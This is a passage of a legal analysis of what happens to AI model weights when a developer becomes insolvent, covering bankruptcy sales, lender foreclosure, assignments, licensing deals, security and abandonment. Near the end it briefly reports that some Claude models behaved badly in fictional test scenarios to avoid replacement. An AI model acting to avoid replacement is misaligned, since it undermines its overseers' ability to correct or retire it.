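The suppliers would have no financial reason to oppose the safer bid, because the foundation would pay for it. The foundation could also ask the judge to protect its interest in the property being sold. Under section 363(e) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, the judge must prohibit or limit a sale as necessary to give the holder of an interest "adequate protection," and the debtor must prove that the protection is adequate. The foundation could also make a credit bid, unless the judge found cause to stop it, but it would need another $440 million in cash to match the higher bid.

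The arrangement's main weakness is that a lien protects only the holder's right to be paid. The $500 million bid exceeds the $360 million of total liens, so the judge could sell the weights free and clear of those liens and pay the foundation in full, but the foundation could not force the buyer to test anything.

The existing lender loses little if the foundation ranks behind it, but it may still insist that the foundation give up its rights to object and to bid. Such agreements are generally enforceable under the Code. A lien that ranked first would be stronger, but lenders would charge for it, because if Larkfield sold for only $280 million, the existing lender would receive $220 million instead of the full amount.

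### Weights that the developer never owned

Larkfield could keep the weights out of its estate by never owning them. A separate company, controlled by a foundation, would own each model from the start of training. Larkfield would train the models under contract and run them under a nonexclusive license from that company.

If Larkfield went bankrupt, its estate would contain the license but not the weights. Larkfield probably could not transfer the license without the consent of the weights' owner, for the same reason that the licensor of its medical assistant's base model may be able to veto a transfer. The owner might also be able to enforce a clause ending the license at insolvency. Section 365(e)(2)(A) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code allows this for licenses that the debtor cannot transfer without consent, although the automatic stay would still apply.

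This arrangement comes closer than the others to binding a buyer. Newco would need its own license, and the owner could write the safety commitments into it. Newco would then have promised to keep them and could lose the right to run the model if it broke them.

If Larkfield trained a model in its own name and later assigned it to the owner, a bankruptcy trustee could challenge the assignment under section 548. Assignments made in the two years before bankruptcy would be the easiest to attack, and they would probably include the newest and most capable model. If Larkfield used a trust that it had set up for its own benefit, the trustee could also reach back ten years for transfers to that trust if Larkfield made them to hinder its creditors.

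Creditors might also ask the court to pool the two companies' assets. The Third Circuit's 2005 *Owens Corning* decision made this difficult. Creditors generally have to show either that the companies ignored their own separateness so badly that creditors treated them as one, or that their affairs are now so tangled that separating them would hurt all creditors. The owner should therefore have its own directors, accounts and records, and Larkfield should tell its lenders who owns the weights.

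This arrangement would leave lenders with much less collateral. If Larkfield's other assets were worth $100 million, its lender would have $100 million of collateral instead of a business worth $500 million. The lender would probably lend much less, or ask the owner to guarantee the loan. A guarantee would undo much of the benefit, because Larkfield's failure could then bankrupt the owner too, and the weights would be in the owner's estate. Investors would object for a similar reason. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and a company that did not own its models would struggle to raise anything close to that.

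### Charitable ownership

The owner's own bankruptcy would be less dangerous if the owner were a charity. Under section 541(f), a tax-exempt charity in bankruptcy can transfer property to an entity that is not a tax-exempt charity, but only under the conditions that would apply outside bankruptcy. Section 363(d)(1) also requires debtors that are not businesses to follow ordinary law when transferring property. If state law required the attorney general or a court to approve a charity's sale of its weights, that requirement would still apply in bankruptcy. Creditors also cannot force a charity into bankruptcy, although they can still sue it or seize collateral.

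Courts take restrictions on charitable gifts seriously. In June 2025 a New York bankruptcy court stopped the Diocese of Buffalo from using the proceeds of a seminary sale to fund a settlement, because donors had given the money for permanent seminary use, according to ABI's *§ 541(c)*. A donor could similarly give a charity money to train a model, on the condition that the charity never release the weights without specified tests. The condition would have to be that specific, because if the charity's purpose were only to develop AI for humanity's benefit, its managers could argue that selling the weights to the highest bidder and spending the money on research served that purpose.

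Section 541(f) protects only what a charity itself owns. The OpenAI Foundation holds shares in OpenAI, so in an OpenAI bankruptcy the section would not cover weights that belonged to the company. The section also does not restrict a transfer to another charity, which might have very different views about safety.

A regulator might block the highest bidder for the charity's collateral, which would make a sale slower and less certain, so a lender would lend less or charge more. The charity could not make up the difference by selling shares in itself, so this arrangement suits a small research organization much better than a company that needs billions of dollars to train its next model.

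### Money set aside for a wind-down

A company that cannot give up its weights could still set aside money to look after them. Suppose it would cost $2 million a month, or $24 million a year, to keep Larkfield's security staff, account for every copy of the weights and run safety tests. If the estate paid for a year of this, suppliers would lose 6 cents on the dollar and might well object.

Larkfield could instead pay the $24 million into an independent trust years before it got into trouble. If the money stayed in Larkfield's own bank account, it would become part of the estate and perhaps the lender's collateral. The trust could start paying on the day Larkfield filed. This trigger would not normally be a forbidden ipso facto clause, because the money would no longer belong to Larkfield. But if unspent money had to go back to Larkfield, the estate could claim the right to it.

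A payment made in the two years before the filing could be a fraudulent transfer unless Larkfield received fair value, and a promise to guard the weights later may be hard to value. Larkfield could reduce the risk by making small payments starting in its early years. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners of nuclear power plants to show that they can pay for decommissioning, and many use trust funds outside their control. A similar rule for AI developers would make the payments easier to defend, because Larkfield would be meeting a legal duty.

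A fund set aside to pay people to guard the weights costs lenders at most the money in it, and they may gain from it, since good security keeps the weights valuable until the sale. The fund's main weakness is that it comes with no authority over the model, so the debtor and the judge still decide who gets the weights.

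## How weights can change hands or be lost without a supervised sale

A judge decides who gets the weights only if the company goes into bankruptcy, and a failing company often has cheaper options. Its lender can seize and sell the weights under state law. Its directors can hand everything to a private liquidator. A larger company can hire the failing company's best staff and license its models, leaving little behind. Most small developers' weights would probably change hands in one of these ways, with far less public scrutiny than Character.AI's sale received. A big developer with creditors in many places is more likely to end up in a bankruptcy court, unless someone rescues it first.

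### Foreclosure by the lender

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs most loans secured by property other than land. *Remedies Outside the Box*, by Cabral and Harmon, explains that a lender can use Article 9 as soon as the borrower defaults, and that the loan agreement defines default. Larkfield might default by letting its cash fall below an agreed minimum, months before it missed a payment.

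The lender can then take the collateral without going to court, provided it does not breach the peace. Larkfield's lender cannot seize weights on a cloud provider's servers the way it could seize a truck, and logging in without permission could be a crime. But the Delaware Code's *Secured party's right to take possession after default* lets a lender require a borrower in default to assemble the collateral and make it available. For weights, that would probably mean handing over the files or the login details. If Larkfield refused, the lender could ask a court to order it to comply.

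The lender can sell, lease or license the collateral, publicly or privately, as a unit or in parcels. Larkfield's lender could license the weights to five companies instead of selling them to one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Disposition of collateral after default*, one state's version of the rule, requires every aspect of the deal to be "commercially reasonable." This standard protects the borrower and other creditors from a careless sale, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the buyer can keep the weights secure. A lender that cared about safety could set eligibility criteria for bidders at a public auction, but Larkfield might complain that the criteria lowered the price.

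The lender has to notify only a few parties before the sale. The Illinois General Assembly's *Notification before disposition of collateral* lists the borrower, any guarantors, and others who hold liens or have told the lender that they claim an interest. It does not list regulators, customers, unsecured suppliers or Larkfield's evaluator. For a business loan, ten days' notice is enough. A lender that wants to be sure of finding every other lienholder searches the public records at least 20 days before sending the notice, so the process takes about 30 days.

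The lender can skip the notice if the collateral "threatens to decline speedily in value." It might argue that weights qualify because newer models make older ones less valuable, but a decline over several months is probably too slow, since the same clause covers perishable goods.

Instead of selling the weights, the lender can propose to keep them in full payment of the debt. If Larkfield does not respond within 20 days, the law treats it as having agreed. Other lienholders can block the proposal by objecting in time, but there is no auction to establish what the weights are worth.

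Under the New York State Senate's *Rights of Transferee of Collateral*, a buyer gets all of Larkfield's rights in the weights, free of the lender's lien and most lower-ranking ones. A buyer that acted in good faith keeps those rights even if the lender broke the rules, but it gets no court order protecting it from successor liability. *Using LMEs in Asset Sales* (Joachim, Kessler and colleagues, 2025) advises buyers in such sales to reduce that risk by changing the business's name, logo, management or staff. Changing the staff could be dangerous for a buyer of Larkfield's model, because the engineers it let go would be the people who knew the model's faults.

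The appeal of foreclosure depends on what the business is worth. If Larkfield could sell for $500 million, a quick private sale at $300 million would pay the lender in full and leave nothing for workers, tax authorities or suppliers. Larkfield's managers could stop the sale by filing for bankruptcy, which triggers the automatic stay. Three suppliers could usually force a bankruptcy too, but the lender does not have to tell them about the sale. If the business is worth only $280 million, the lender is the only creditor with money at stake, and a bankruptcy would mostly add cost and delay. The developers in the worst financial shape are therefore the most likely to lose their weights without a hearing.

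### Assignment for the benefit of creditors

A company can also choose its own liquidator through an assignment for the benefit of creditors. It transfers all its assets to an assignee, who sells them and pays the creditors. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Assignment for Benefit of Creditors Act* (2025), a model law for states to adopt, explains that the procedure grew out of trust law, with the creditors as beneficiaries. Under the act, the assignee cannot be a creditor or an insider of the company.

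States differ in how closely courts supervise assignments for the benefit of creditors. Florida's courts oversee them, while in California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, they usually take place out of court. Under the model law, an assignment can run from start to finish without a judge unless someone raises a dispute. Alabama, Arizona, Iowa, Nebraska and Utah had adopted it almost unchanged by July 2026, according to Covington's *The Uniform Assignment for Benefit of Creditors Act* (2026). Delaware adopted a version that requires more notice to creditors and keeps a prominent role for its Court of Chancery.

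In California, creditors may hear about an assignment after the assets are gone. *Code of Civil Procedure section 1802* gives the assignee 30 days after accepting the assignment to notify creditors, shareholders and other interested parties on a list that the company provides. A state should be on the list as a creditor if Larkfield owed it penalties, but might not be if it was only worried about the model.

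The law firm JMBM describes a case in which a company called West Coast Distributors made an assignment a month after a creditor, Callcom, won a fraud judgment against it. Three days later, the assignee sold everything to a new company owned by West Coast's insiders for $20,000 in cash and the assumption of $4.7 million in supposed secured debt. In 2011, a California appeals court agreed with Callcom that the sale was a fraudulent transfer. The court also suggested that the assignee should have notified creditors before selling, which JMBM considers inaccurate. The opinion is unpublished, so it does little to settle whether notice is required in other assignments.

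The three routes compare as follows:

| | Section 363 sale | Assignment in California | Article 9 foreclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the sale | The debtor or a trustee | An assignee the company chooses | The lender |
| Judge's approval | Required | Not normally required | Not required |
| Who gets notice | Creditors and others with an interest, before the sale | Creditors and shareholders, up to 30 days after the assignment | The borrower, guarantors and other lienholders, usually 10 days before the sale |
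| Public record of the terms | Court filings | Usually none | Usually none |
| Privacy ombudsman | Required for some sales of personal data | None | None |
| Order freeing the buyer from successor liability | Usually | No | No |

If Character.AI had used a California assignment, its buyer could have owned the platform before the states learned who the buyer was. The states would have had no draft contract to review and no ombudsman to persuade. They could still have sued under their own laws, but they would have lost what was probably their main source of leverage, the company's need for approval to close the sale.

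In one respect, promises are safer outside bankruptcy. Covington notes that an assignee, unlike a bankruptcy trustee, generally cannot ignore a contract term that forbids a transfer. The Bankruptcy Code's rules against ipso facto clauses also do not apply. A contract that gave Larkfield's weights to a safety foundation at insolvency might therefore work if nobody filed for bankruptcy. But the lender and suppliers could lose up to $500 million, so they would have strong reason to force a bankruptcy filing or challenge the transfer under state fraudulent-transfer law.

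Covington also warns that assignments can become slow and expensive when a company has many creditors and assets in several states. A buyer paying hundreds of millions of dollars will usually want a free-and-clear order. Both considerations would push a company of Larkfield's size toward Chapter 11.

### Hiring and licensing deals

Some AI companies in difficulty have avoided insolvency by letting a larger company hire their staff and license their technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including two of its three co-founders. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license the large models Inflection had trained. In June 2024 Amazon licensed the technology of Adept, which was building AI agents, and hired its chief executive and much of its team.

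These deals move a developer's staff to another company but leave its safety commitments behind. Inflection kept its weights and continued to exist as a company, and two months later it was one of the 16 organizations that signed the Seoul commitments, although most of its staff had left. Microsoft, which received the license, signed them too, but nothing about the structure of the deal required the licensee to make the same pledge.

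Such a deal also doesn't require a judge's approval or notice to creditors. A competition authority may examine it, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority did with Inflection. In September 2024 the authority decided that the hiring and the related agreements amounted to a merger, then cleared it. Its review was about competition, and safety pledges have no obvious place in such a review.

A hiring and licensing deal may only postpone a developer's bankruptcy. In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's two co-founders and licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 about 26 months later. By then at least one other company, Google, had a license to some of its technology, and no term in the bankruptcy sale could restrict how Google used it.

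In May 2025, after Builder.ai had lowered its sales estimates, the lender Viola Credit reportedly took $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving about $5 million. Builder.ai was insolvent within days. Chafetz and colleagues cite a press report that questioned whether programmers were doing by hand the work attributed to the company's AI. They recommend that bankruptcy lawyers bring in technical experts early to check what a debtor owns. A trustee needs to know whether a company has a trained model before they can secure it.

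### How likely a leading developer is to fail

The largest developers have much more room to recover than Builder.ai did. Chafetz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies raised $67.3 billion in venture capital in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic alone has raised about twice that since it was founded, and it was not close to insolvency in the first half of 2026. But by Mowshowitz's figures, its cash would cover only about a sixth of its computing commitments, and the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

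If a developer of that size ran short of money, a rescue or purchase would be much more likely than an auction of its weights. Its cloud providers and chip suppliers, some of which are also shareholders, would lose a major customer if it failed, so they would have good reason to defer payments, invest more or buy the company while its staff were still there. Stability AI, a smaller developer that makes image generators, got this kind of help in June 2024, when investors put in new money and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt.

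This reasoning is weakest in a general collapse in AI investment, which is when a leading developer is most likely to fail. The collapse would hurt potential rescuers too, and several developers might need help at once. Few companies could take on hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts even in a good year. In a collapse, a buyer might prefer to let the developer file for bankruptcy, reject those contracts and sell the models.

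A rescue before insolvency is usually better for legally binding safety commitments, but it does not make voluntary pledges any safer. If the rescuer buys the whole company, the binding commitments stay with it, as they would in a reorganization under new owners.

### Guarding the weights during a case

Someone has to guard the weights until it is settled who gets them, because the file is easy to move. If Larkfield's model has a trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes, the weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes.

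Staff who expect to lose their jobs may leave before anyone revokes their access, and an unpaid cloud provider may suspend the account or eventually delete it. In bankruptcy, the automatic stay partly protects Larkfield from suppliers trying to collect old debts, but Larkfield must still pay for the service it uses after filing. Chafetz and colleagues note that debtors often borrow against substantially all their assets to fund a Chapter 11 case, and that a company with unclear rights in its models may struggle to do so.

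The lender has the best reason to pay for security and testing. At $2 million a month, three months would cost $6 million, or 1.2 percent of a $500 million sale. If someone stole the model and posted it online, most of that price could be lost. Section 506(c) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the debtor or trustee charge a lender's collateral for the reasonable and necessary costs of preserving it, to the extent that the lender benefits. But lenders often demand a waiver of this right before they let a debtor spend their cash collateral. They may also pay for security but refuse to pay for safety tests, because the tests do more to protect the public than to preserve the sale price.

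Bidders pose a different risk because they want to inspect what they are buying. Larkfield can safely show them test results, training records and contracts, and let them query the model on Larkfield's servers, but giving them the weights would be reckless. If Larkfield gave a copy to each of seven bidders, the number in 23andMe's auction, the six who lost could keep the model, and Larkfield would have only their word that they had deleted it. Giving a foreign bidder access could also break export rules.

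A confidentiality agreement lets Larkfield sue a bidder that keeps a copy, and trade-secret law may let it seek an injunction. Neither helps much once the weights are public, because anyone can download them and the information is no longer secret. The seller's own copies may also remain on backups and old test servers after the closing, and a liquidator may later sell those machines without knowing what is on them.

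### Abandonment and *Midlantic*

The lender will stop paying for security when the weights are worth less than it costs to guard them. This could happen quickly to older models. In bankruptcy, a trustee can then abandon property under section 554, after notice and a hearing, if it is burdensome or of inconsequential value to the estate. Abandoned property normally goes back to whoever has the right to possess it, which would usually be Larkfield, which might have no employees by then. A lender with a lien could foreclose on the weights under Article 9.

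The U.S. Supreme Court limited the trustee's power to abandon property in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources processed waste oil in New York and New Jersey and had accepted about 470,000 gallons contaminated with toxic chemicals called PCBs. After it went bankrupt, the trustee could not sell the New York site because the mortgages exceeded its value even before cleanup costs. The bankruptcy court let him abandon it. He then removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million decontaminating most of the site.

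The Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards." A bankruptcy court must set conditions that adequately protect the public before it allows such an abandonment. But the Court called this exception narrow in a footnote. It does not cover "speculative or indeterminate" future violations, and the laws must address imminent and identifiable harm.

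To use *Midlantic*, a state would first need a law that the abandonment would break. SB 53 might qualify, because it requires a large frontier developer to have a framework that covers how it secures unreleased weights, and to follow that framework. SB 53 would not help if Larkfield's revenue had already fallen below the threshold, or if Larkfield had already released the abandoned model. The state would also have to show that the harm was imminent, which is harder for stored weights than for leaking oil. Test results showing that the model could help someone make a pathogen would identify the hazard, and evidence of attempted break-ins would help show that it was imminent. Without both kinds of evidence, a judge could easily call the danger speculative.

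The case for conditions is stronger on cost. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, objected that the ruling would force trustees to spend creditors' money on cleanups. He thought notifying the authorities would almost always be enough, except in an emergency that only the trustee could guard against. Deleting weights costs very little compared with removing 470,000 gallons of oil, and the trustee may be the only person with the passwords. A judge could reasonably require the trustee to offer the weights to a suitable public agency and then destroy every copy the estate controls. Creditors would lose almost nothing, because the trustee would already have shown that the weights were a burden or worth little.

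### Anthropic's commitment to preserve its weights

Deleting old models would conflict with a promise that at least one leading developer has made. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers every model the company has released publicly and, from then on, every model it puts to significant internal use. Anthropic gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, some Claude models behaved badly in fictional test scenarios to avoid replacement, and, most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

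In its November 2025 text, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights for at least the company's lifetime. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, adds an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, which would cover a model deletion order. In it, Anthropic also says it will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. The document does not name a custodian or provide funding for this.

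Read literally, the promise would still apply during a bankruptcy, because a company in Chapter 11 continues to exist and a liquidating company usually survives as a legal shell for some time after selling everything. But the promise is voluntary, so a Chapter 7 trustee would have no duty to honor it. The trustee could sell the newest models, abandon the old ones and stop paying for storage.

Anthropic could make the promise more likely to be kept by placing copies of its retired models with an independent archive while it is still solvent. The archive would have to guard them for decades, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft. If Anthropic later sold its models, a buyer paying for exclusive control would probably want the archive's copies destroyed.
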